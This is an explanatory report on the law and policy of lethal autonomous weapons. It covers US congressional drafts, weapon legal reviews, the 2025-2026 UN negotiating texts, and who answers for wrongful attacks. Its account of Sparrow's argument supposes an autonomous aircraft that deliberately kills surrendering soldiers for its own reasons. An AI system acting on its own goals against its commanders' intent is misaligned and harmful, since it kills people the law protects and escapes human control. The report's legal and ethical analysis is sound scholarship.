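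The bill also doesn't settle what human judgement means. Its two "levels of human judgment" describe how dangerous a weapon would be if it failed. The first covers weapons that pose little or no risk to life, and the second covers those that pose a moderate to high risk. Almost any armed drone would be at the second level, but the definitions don't specify how much judgement people must exercise at either level. The draft also bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Because that phrase is undefined, it is hard to know which attacks the ban would prohibit.

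The bill improves on the directive in one respect, because it would require routine testing to ensure that weapons meet "defined safety, security, and effectiveness parameters". The Department, rather than Congress, would have to set the values for those parameters.

Much of the text comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days before the committee finished its draft. The committee changed their bill's requirement for "continuous and rigorous human oversight" to "appropriate human oversight". Under the original bill, approvals would expire after three years. The under secretary for research and engineering would conduct both reviews, and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The under secretary for policy, whose job is not to develop or buy weapons, would no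 longer have to approve the weapon.

The Coons and Reed bill would also let the defense secretary exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if the secretary finds it "safer and more reliable for the intended use" than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defense committees, and any of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. The committee's summary of its draft does not mention this provision.

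The exception resembles Ronald Arkin's view that machines should do better than soldiers, but it compares the weapon with machines that people supervise, which are probably harder to beat. To apply the exception honestly, the Pentagon would have to measure how often supervised weapons attack the wrong target. The bill does not define "safer" or specify how much testing is enough. As drafted, the exception would also exempt the weapon from the bill's monitoring, testing and three-year renewal rules. That is a mistake, because the weapon could lose its advantage as its surroundings change and enemies learn to fool it.

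The House draft is less detailed. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would give the Department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The update would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. These procedures would help investigators establish who made which decision, though they would not make a weapon more accurate. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) also lists a House programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents across the Department.

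Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not directly address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant one. They suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to reconsider them as the technology changes. Opponents could then let the rules lapse.

Neither chamber's wording is certain to survive, and the House and Senate must agree on a single text before anything becomes law. On 14 July, a motion to move towards debating the Senate bill won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). Supporters tried again on 27 July. In October, PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* still listed the bill as in committee.

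### How a new command could affect approvals

The directive separates the organisations that acquire weapons from the commanders who use them. The armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies develop or buy weapons and submit them for review. Combatant commanders, who run military operations, must use the weapons as approved. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could do both jobs.

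Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". Vincent reports that the team setting it up is due to discuss these and the command's acquisition powers with Congress by 31 December. According to the team's memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

Vincent reports no change to weapon approvals, so a drone that the new command bought would need the same senior reviews as any other, unless a revised directive changes the rules. Special Operations Command is a precedent, because the directive already treats it like an armed service for this purpose.

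Testing may be a bigger problem. The Senate draft would permit a similar organisation, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, but Field points out that it would not require one. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, the head of this command would be the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. The same officer could then be responsible both for getting drones to troops quickly and for determining whether the drones were ready.

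A single command might notice a recurring fault sooner than several services working separately. But its commander would be under pressure to show that the drones worked, and the independent office that should check the results is now much smaller.

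## What do other governments and the treaty talks require?

American approval rules cover only American weapons. The nearest thing to a shared rule is in Additional Protocol I, a treaty that more than 170 states have joined. Its article 36 requires each of them to carry out a weapon review, a legal examination of any new weapon it studies, develops, buys or adopts. Governments have also spent years discussing common rules for lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but by late November 2026 they had not agreed whether such rules should be binding.

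### What a weapon review has to establish

Under article 36, a government must determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon "in some or all circumstances". Each government reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The article does not prescribe a method for the review.

The article does not bind the United States, Israel or Türkiye, which are not parties to the Protocol, but the American directive also requires legal reviews. Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one of the group's debates.

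Reviewers can learn most of what they need to know about a rifle or an unguided bomb from its design, its accuracy and the wounds it causes. An autonomous weapon is harder to review because its lawfulness also depends on how its software classifies objects. Reviewers can't determine that by reading the code of a program that learned from examples. They need its error rates for each class of object, the test conditions, and the number of independent encounters behind each figure.

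Those data may support different answers for different places. Because precision depends on the base rate, reviewers could reasonably permit a system in a sea area full of warships and prohibit it in a town. Article 36 allows this with the words "in some or all circumstances", but it sets no acceptable error rate, so reviewers have to decide how many errors make a weapon unlawful.

Australian lawyers have done some of the most practical work on this. Damian Copeland, a former military lawyer, has proposed adding a "functional" review to the traditional legal review. Reviewers would list the legally regulated tasks that the machine would take over from a person, such as telling a military vehicle from a civilian one, and ask whether it can perform each of them lawfully. The lawyers have to start early, because engineers can't test for a legal requirement they haven't been given. Australia's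 government has also described to the expert group a chain of controls that runs from design and testing to rules of engagement.

Governments disagree about how realistic the tests must be. In the expert group, Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted the text to call for "realistic" simulations. Britain wanted to require simulations only when necessary, since other evidence might establish how a weapon performs. Britain's argument is reasonable, but software that will operate around camouflage and crowds has to be tested with them before its first attack, in a simulator or on a range.

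### Which software changes need a new review?

A review covers a weapon as it was at the time of the review, but software changes often. The expert group discussed a rule that states should review any modification with a "significant" effect on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Some delegations had trouble with the alternative "substantial", and Britain preferred "material", which it said was more familiar to weapons lawyers.

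An engineer can't tell from any of the three words what to measure. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 vehicles in each of ten equally common civilian classes. Retraining halves the rate for nine classes but raises it to 5 in 1,000 for grain trucks. The average falls from 1 to 0.95 in 1,000, so a programme manager could call the change an improvement that needs no review, even though grain trucks are now five times as likely to be wrongly attacked. A workable trigger for a new review would therefore apply to each class separately, and the first review could set it in advance.

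Lawyers could then rely on automatic retesting for routine updates and review the weapon again only when its performance on a class fell by more than the agreed amount. This screening isn't possible for a weapon that keeps learning in flight.

### What individual governments have published

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. They put into practice five principles from a 2022 policy: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for its AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks, plan testing throughout a system's life, and refer riskier projects to more senior people. The 2022 policy also says that weapons that identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate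 human involvement".

JSP 936 covers far more than weapons, from logistics to office software, which helps explain why it sets no acceptable error rate for choosing targets. A team could follow the document's procedures and still have to decide for itself what standard its weapon must meet.

In June 2025, Japan's Ministry of Defense published narrower guidelines, which cover only research and development of equipment that uses AI. Officials first classify a project by whether the AI could affect the use of destructive force. Higher-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review, which rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons, and a technical review of matters such as reliability, safety and transparency. Japan is stricter than Britain about what it will build but, like Britain, it leaves the required level of reliability to each project.

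Much less is public about the rules that Russian, Chinese and Israeli forces follow, so their diplomatic positions have to serve as a guide. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. It supports human control but wants each state to choose the form. It also said that autonomous weapons could greatly reduce harm in war. Ronald Arkin makes a similar argument but, unlike Russia, requires someone to show first that the machine performs better than soldiers.

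China supports new rules in principle but has defined the weapons they would cover very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any point, nobody can stop it, it kills indiscriminately, and it evolves beyond human expectations. On a plain reading, a weapon must have all five, so a drone that someone could shut down would not be banned even if it repeatedly attacked the wrong targets.

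Israel appears to have published nothing comparable to the American directive, and it has argued that existing law is enough. In December 2023 it abstained, as did China, when the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution calling for a UN report on autonomous weapons.

### The negotiating text of December 2025

The expert group works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as governments commented. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still fits this description if a person sets the target's parameters, as when a commander tells a drone to look for missile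 launchers.

The prohibitions mostly restate existing law. States may not use systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law, and they may not direct any system at civilians. They also may not use a system whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. This last ban is the most useful for regulating drones that search for targets, because an army that has never tested a drone's software in a town can hardly anticipate what it will do there.

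"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" comes next. The text does not define the phrase but lists measures that states should take to ensure it:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of legal obligations and regard for ethics;
- effects that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control, with limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements;
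- mission parameters that the system cannot significantly change by itself, including by learning during the mission;
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects".

These measures are close to what engineers call operating limits, but the list gives no numerical values. None of them requires a person to approve each attack. The fourth suits a jammed drone, because a drone that no longer receives orders can still destroy itself when its time limit expires.

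On a literal reading of the last measure, states should not use these weapons against people at all, because soldiers are not objects. Few readers seem to take it that way. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC (2026) still asked for an explicit ban on systems that target people. The ICRC would also limit targets to things that are military by nature, so an autonomous weapon could attack a tank but not an office block that an army has taken over.

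The text recommends legal reviews, new reviews after significant modifications, and testing that includes realistic simulations. It also recommends that states reduce bias in the software and people's tendency to trust it too much. Because these are only recommendations, a state that skipped the tests would break no rule. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026), an account of a January meeting, reports that some observers objected, arguing that testing and reviews should be obligations. Another part of the text covers accountability.

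### How the duty of predictability disappeared

An earlier version called on states to make the effects of these weapons "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The December text omits this. The Chair's team had been streamlining paragraphs to avoid duplication, but the phrase "anticipated and controlled" overlaps only partly with the deleted wording. A commander might correctly anticipate that a drone will hit the wrong vehicle one time in five, which makes the drone predictable in a sense but not reliable.

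Human Rights Watch wanted the sentence restored because it considers those four qualities essential to meaningful control, and participants in the January meeting made similar requests. The words returned in the draft report, which the UN's disarmament office dates to 7 July (UNODA, 2026), but were later removed.

| Version | Duty |
|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | Effects adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
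| 18 December 2025 | Effects adequately anticipated and controlled |
| 7 July 2026 | Operation predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
| 3 September 2026 | Predictable, reliable and traceable; "explainable" gone |
| Adopted report, 4 September 2026 | All four words gone |

The ICRC (2026) told delegations before the last session that this paragraph helped put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Mexico, Peru and Ukraine supported the paragraph. Ukraine's delegate called it common sense, since any responsible user wants a reliable weapon. Ukraine's support is significant because it has more reason than most governments to want autonomous drones quickly.

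Other governments had reasonable questions about the text. The United Arab Emirates and others asked how much predictability it would require, and Australia, France and Singapore wanted to restore "adequately" or "sufficiently". Britain argued that "traceable" is a technical term for the ability to reconstruct the data and logic behind an output, so "explainable" would be enough. A compromise along these lines looked possible. Chile mainly regretted that the next draft dropped "explainable" and a separate paragraph on manufacture, but it was still ready to join a consensus.

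The remaining words were deleted on the last day. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had pushed the deletions through in a closed meeting, with UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of most delegations, and smaller teams struggled to keep up. This account comes from *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a summary by Tan (2026) for the Chinese state agency Xinhua.

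According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the deletions included a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected. If this requirement meant checking every target before every strike, it would have ruled out most uses of the weapons the text defines. A requirement to approve types of target beforehand would have been much easier to accept.

Tan notes that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains provisions similar to some of those deleted, so American officials are unlikely to have thought all of them unworkable. They may have objected to accepting them internationally, or have wanted to avoid constraints while the Pentagon rewrites the directive.

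None of these drafts, even the strongest, sets a maximum false engagement rate, a minimum precision or a required amount of testing. Neither does the adopted report, which also dropped the word "reliable". Treaties can contain such numbers, and the CCW already sets numerical limits on mines. One figure would not suit every autonomous weapon. A treaty could still require each state to set a figure for each weapon and record the evidence, but no draft includes such a requirement.

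### What the expert group adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus at the end of the session on 4 September. Delegates had stopped the clock that afternoon, and they finished in the early hours of the next day.

The group's agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, in paragraph 25, now describes their parts as "operating together", which the Chair thought meant the same as "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) disputes that with the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two arguably operate together.

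The difference is larger for networks in which any of several sensors may find the target and any of several programs may choose it. Under the new wording, equipment that is not a weapon might need an article 36 review because it could supply data for an autonomous attack. That would be a heavy burden for equipment such as weather stations, but a review seems right for command software that picks targets for drones, because the software makes the targeting decision.

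On the last day the Chair also put on record how the group understood a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript, it means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon picks the individual objects, the weapon still falls within the description. This is close to the American distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank, and it leaves the same problem of what happens when the formation scatters.

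Several other protections were removed. Paragraph 34 of the July draft was against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot be used lawfully. The Chair had removed it by 3 September, when Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines expressed regret, according to a United Nations transcript. The paragraph had weaknesses, including an exception that let states keep such weapons for training and countermeasures. But without it, the report mostly restricts use, so the first check might come after a state has paid for the weapon.

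Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that the final version removed references to design and development, cut ethical considerations, and narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of armed conflict. The narrower scope matters for any government that sends such a drone after suspected criminals, because outside armed conflict police may use lethal force only under much stricter rules.

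The report kept the requirement for human judgement and control, measures to limit risk, and a provision on legal reviews. The Chair told the September preparatory meeting that people must still be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. A reviewer could fairly argue that this understanding requires measuring the weapon's error rate.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the report restates only obligations a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to the Protocol, so on that reading the report would not bind it to article 36. It also said that the report's references to control don't require constant direct human control over a weapon.

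### The review conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, where most governments wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, which has 128 parties according to the legal news site Jurist. By the middle of the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, using a looser test that included those only open to a binding instrument as well as those that supported one.

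Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporters. They argued that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria had warned in September that without common rules each country would develop its own interpretation. Governments already disagree about how much doubt rules out an attack, which is good evidence for Austria's warning.

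The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and said that existing law already governs these weapons. Reuters had reported in March, in an article carried by ThePrint, that both governments thought existing law sufficient. Distinction, proportionality and precautions do apply to an attack whatever weapon carries it out, but those rules do not specify how to establish that software can follow them. A voluntary norm would help only with governments that chose to observe it.

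Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority's proposal was weakened over the week. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday it had become a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed able to explain, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, 21 November, the text on the screen still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and its delegation was said to have no instructions allowing it to accept any negotiations.

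The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to do it. Governments will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Switzerland is right that the group now has to produce an instrument, whereas before it only had to list elements for one. But the United States and Russia can each still block a binding text at the end.

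Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. Russia has called that approach counterproductive. A treaty made that way could be stricter, and might require states to set and disclose error rates, but it would bind only the governments that joined it, and the United States and Russia have never joined the landmine treaty.

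## Who answers under international law for a wrongful attack?

Existing international law already covers attacks by autonomous weapons, whatever the outcome of the treaty talks. It requires states to make reparation for breaches and individuals to stand trial for war crimes. A state can be responsible for an attack even when no individual is guilty of a war crime, and autonomous weapons are likely to make this more common.

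### The responsibility of the state

The Articles on State Responsibility set out the general rules. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed them in 2001. Courts treat most of the Articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it, even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey orders.

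Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and requires it to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it did join a 1907 Hague convention with nearly the same rule.

A drone's choice of target would almost certainly count as an act of the armed forces, even though the drone is not a person, because members of those forces launched it. In its 2022 report, the United Nations expert group accepted that states are responsible for wrongful acts involving these weapons. A state is responsible even if a private company wrote the software. In the strike on the school in Minab, the United States would be responsible for the conduct of its forces whether the Maven software or an analyst had proposed the site.

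A state responsible for a wrongful attack has to end any continuing breach and make full reparation. Reparation means restoring what it can, compensating for other losses and, where neither is enough, acknowledging the wrong or apologising. For an autonomous weapon, ending the breach could mean grounding every aircraft with the same software.

### Is an honest error a breach?

Suppose a government has approved a drone on good evidence that it attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. A commander uses it within its operating limits, and the drone destroys a grain truck with a family inside. The attack is attributable to the state, but it is much less clear that the state has broken the law.

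Under the Articles, whether a breach requires fault depends on the particular rule. The Protocol says that civilians shall not be "the object of attack". On a strict reading, the truck was the object of the attack, so the state broke the rule however careful it had been. Armed forces generally prefer a reading under which an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach, and the state is responsible only if its forces meant to attack civilians or failed to take feasible precautions.

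The second reading is awkward to apply here because the commander who sent the drone had no belief about that particular truck. If a pilot had fired, investigators could ask whether it was reasonable to believe the truck was a missile launcher. With the drone, they would have to ask whether it was reasonable to launch it, given its test results, the expected traffic and the alternatives. Staying within the approved error rate would not be enough if an operator on a working data link could have caught most of the errors, because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

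A state can be liable for an attack that hits civilians even if it did not mean to hit them. In June 1998, Eritrean aircraft set out to bomb the airport at Mekele in Ethiopia, but two sorties hit a neighbourhood with a school and killed more than 50 civilians. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a tribunal the two governments set up after their war, was not convinced that Eritrea had deliberately targeted the neighbourhood, but in 2004 it found Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions.

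An honest error also becomes harder to excuse when it happens again. Once an investigation shows that a drone mistook a grain truck for a launcher, the army can foresee similar attacks by any aircraft in the fleet, because they all run the same program.

There are good reasons to apply the strict reading to autonomous weapons. The state, not the victims, chose the error rate, and it would owe them compensation rather than face a criminal conviction. But this reading does not match what governments usually do after mistaken attacks, which is to pay something while denying any legal duty to do so.

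### Why victims seldom obtain reparation

In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed aboard the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down eight years earlier. Payments are usually far smaller when no government presses the victims' case. After an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people, the United States offered about $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury.

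The law of state responsibility mainly governs what states owe one another. A victim's government can bring a claim, but it may instead trade the claim away in a peace settlement. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have consented. Courts have been reluctant to find that the law of war gives individuals a directly enforceable right to compensation, and lawsuits in national courts also face obstacles such as state immunity.

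Autonomous weapons also make fault hard to prove. Unless courts adopt the strict reading, a victim's family would have to show that the army tested the drone too little or sent it to the wrong place, but the army holds the test results and flight records and has probably classified them.

Victims are more likely to be paid when someone other than the responsible state controls the money. After Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, the UN Security Council took a share of Iraq's oil revenue, and a UN commission eventually paid $52.4 billion from that money to about 1.5 million claimants. The Eritrea-Ethiopia commission had no similar source of money. In 2009 it awarded Ethiopia about $174 million and Eritrea about $164 million, and neither government appears to have paid.

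### Who could be guilty of a war crime?

The Kunduz attack also shows that a breach of the law of armed conflict is not necessarily a war crime. The American military's investigation found that some personnel had violated that law, but that none of them knew they were attacking a hospital. The military concluded that an unintentional act of this kind was not a war crime. It disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none.

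Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The crimes most relevant here are intentionally directing an attack at civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An honest mistake about the target normally rules out the first of these crimes.

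Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is enough for criminal liability. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that reckless attacks on civilians could be criminal. ICC judges suggested in 2007 that knowingly accepting a risk might be enough under article 30 of the Rome Statute, but later decisions have required virtual certainty that the harm would occur. Some scholars argue that recklessness can still be enough for the specific crime of attacking civilians.

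Error rates make this dispute more pressing. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles it encounters. A commander who sends it past 50 vehicles on one mission takes about a 5 percent risk of a wrongful attack. An official who approves it for a campaign in which it will pass 10,000 vehicles can be more than 99.99 percent certain of at least one wrongful attack. The official is much further from any one attack than the commander, but has the virtual certainty that the ICC looks for.

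Knowing that some attacks will go wrong is unlikely to be enough for a conviction, because it is different from directing an attack at civilians. If the two were the same, almost anyone who ordered a long bombing campaign would be a war criminal. But the more often a weapon attacks civilians, the weaker this defence becomes. If officials approved a drone that they knew would attack every vehicle in a town, a court could reasonably infer that they intended to attack the civilian ones.

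| Person | Clear case of guilt | Case with no obvious crime |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Launches the drone at a market in order to kill shoppers | Launches it as ordered, within its limits, and it attacks a bus |
| Commander | Orders it into a town knowing that it will attack every vehicle there | Relies on a careless estimate of civilian traffic |
| Approving official | Approves it to help a commander who plans to attack civilians | Approves it after too little testing |
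| Developer | Programs it to attack members of an ethnic group | Fails to report a fault that later kills civilians |

A supplier is guilty of assisting someone else's crime only if they knew about it. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch, who owned a pest control firm, and his deputy to death for supplying poison gas that they knew the SS was using to kill people. The ICC's rule on assistance is stricter, because the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A developer who was only careless about testing would not be guilty under either rule.

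The ICC's reach is limited too. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Türkiye are not members, though the court can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory, such as Ukraine's. National military law can punish lesser faults, including negligence, but convictions for mistaken attacks are rare even when people choose the targets. After two American fighters shot down two Black Hawk helicopters in 1994, Trsek recounts, the lead pilot received immunity in return for his testimony. The military charged his wingman with 26 counts of negligent homicide, but neither man received more than administrative penalties. The captain of the Vincennes never faced charges and received several medals.

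### Why command responsibility fits badly

Article 28 of the Rome Statute looks more promising because the prosecution has less to prove. Military commanders are guilty if they knew, or should have known, that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes. A commander can therefore be convicted for what amounts to serious negligence.

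Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone cannot commit one. It has no intent, so if it attacks a family by mistake, the commander has not failed to prevent a war crime. A commander who should have known that the software was unreliable has been careless with equipment, which article 28 does not cover. The duty to punish also makes little sense for drones, because grounding one or deleting its software will not deter others.

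The article on command responsibility still applies when the subordinate is a person. If operators use autonomous drones to murder civilians and their commander ignores reports of the killings, the commander is as guilty as if the operators had used rifles.

Trsek uses the term "command responsibility" more loosely, to mean that whoever made the relevant decision is accountable for it. He thinks it absurd to blame fighter pilots for identification errors beyond visual range, when they depend entirely on electronic information. He proposes holding leaders responsible for the confidence level they set, which is a sensible way to decide who should be accountable. Setting that level does not by itself make leaders criminals, because accepting a risk falls short of the intent that the ICC requires.

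Governments could close part of this gap by making it an offence to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly or with gross negligence. Prosecutors could then charge commanders for their own decision to deploy the weapon, without having to treat the machine as a subordinate.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), makes a moral objection that new offences might not answer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

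1. It is wrong to wage war with a weapon unless somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon learns from experience and acts for reasons of its own, so the people behind it cannot fully predict or control what it does.
3. Its programmers are not responsible for choices that arise from what it learned later, especially if they warned the buyer that it might act unpredictably.
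4. The officer who sends it into battle is not responsible for choices beyond the officer's control.
5. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can really punish it.
6. There is nobody else to hold responsible, so using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. It does this for its own military reasons, such as avoiding having to guard prisoners, and not because it has misidentified them. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' full control but not enough to bear full responsibility.

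The second premise assumes a far more independent machine than any drone now in use. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) describes such a machine as having "a loop of its own" and says that none exists. A drone that mistakes a grain truck for a launcher is more like a faulty instrument than a disobedient soldier. Still, a weaker version of the premise is true of present software. It may be impossible to foresee which particular object a trained program will misidentify, even if its error rate is known.

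### Replies to Sparrow

The simplest answer is that whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible. People can be responsible for taking a risk even if they cannot control the outcome. Releasing a dangerous dog in a park, for example, is wrong partly because the person who releases it cannot choose whom it bites. *Warfare* likewise suggests that it makes more sense to blame the operator than the tool, but also that it may be unfair to blame the person who switched the weapon on for an unpredictable action.

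How unfair it is to hold an operator responsible depends on what the operator knew. If the army tells an operator that a drone errs once in 1,000 encounters and the true figure is once in 20, the operator has done nothing wrong. The fault may lie with the people who tested the drone or withheld the results. Operators can therefore fairly be held responsible only if the army keeps good evidence about the drone's performance and gives it to them.

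Another reply is that ordinary weapons leave the same gap. A bomb's guidance can fail even if nobody was careless. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, the Pentagon punished nobody, although people had made every decision. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for a failure within a properly set tolerance level, just as engineers are not to blame when a bridge collapses in a flood far worse than any it was required to withstand.

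This is a good answer to the claim that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death, but a weaker defence of using many more weapons that cause such deaths. The analogy also assumes that somebody has set the tolerance properly, and no government has published one for choosing targets.

Responsibility could also be assigned in advance. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a sufficiently senior person could voluntarily accept responsibility for whatever the weapon does. In the United States, the senior officials who approve autonomous weapons would be obvious candidates.

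Signing a form does not make an official guilty of a crime, and it would be unjust to imprison someone for an error that no reasonable care could have prevented. But it could be fair to require the official to explain the decision in public, accept a professional penalty or resign. Sparrow's argument is strongest against criminal punishment, which requires personal guilt. It is much weaker against these other kinds of responsibility, and weakest against requiring the state to pay compensation.

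### War torts

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or shoot down an airliner without anybody having acted intentionally or recklessly. There would then be nobody to prosecute. She proposes that states answer for such "war torts", which she defines as serious violations of the law of war that give rise to state responsibility. A tort is a wrong usually remedied by compensation rather than punishment, and Crootof notes that modern tort law developed in response to industrial accidents.

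Under liability without fault, victims would have to show that the state's weapon caused the harm, but not that anyone had been careless. They would not need the test records or have to establish whether an honest error is a breach. A 1972 treaty provides a precedent by making states absolutely liable for damage that their space objects cause on the ground. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

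If an attacker had to pay compensation for each false engagement, it would also have a financial reason to set a higher decision threshold for firing or to fund better testing.

Several objections are serious:

- **Governments may refuse.** States that have resisted even voluntary commitments on reliability are unlikely to accept open-ended bills. The space treaty covers rare accidents, whereas a war can produce thousands of claims.
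- **Payment could come to look like a licence.** A rich state might treat civilian deaths as an operating cost. Crootof intends war torts to supplement criminal law, so deliberate attacks would still be crimes, but a quick payment could reduce the pressure to investigate whether an attack was deliberate.
- **Claims are hard to verify in wartime.** The attacker may control the evidence about which weapon struck, while the other side has an incentive to exaggerate its losses.
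- **Liability could favour worse weapons.** Suppose a commander can use artillery that would probably kill four civilians or an autonomous drone that would probably kill two. If the state has to pay only for harm by autonomous weapons, the drone costs more.

Crootof's later article, *War Torts* (2022), largely avoids the last problem by proposing that states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the attack was lawful or involved an autonomous weapon. A state would then pay more for using the artillery. But this proposal would cost governments far more, so they are even less likely to agree to it.

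### What the UN text says about accountability

The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" under existing law for their decisions about these weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility and accountability to a machine. This idea goes back to guiding principles that the group agreed in 2019, reprinted by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The draft does not create liability without fault.

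Under the draft, states must then ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". They must take appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by people or on territory under their jurisdiction. They must also have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations. They *should* also provide understandable controls, guidance and training, partly to reduce the risk of unintended engagements.

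These provisions rule out blaming the machine but do not identify which person is to blame. A chain of command ensures that some officer ordered each launch, but if everyone in the chain acted reasonably on the information they had, the draft gives no reason to punish any of them. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) likewise says the chain of command is valuable because it lets a human assess whether an attack complies with the law.

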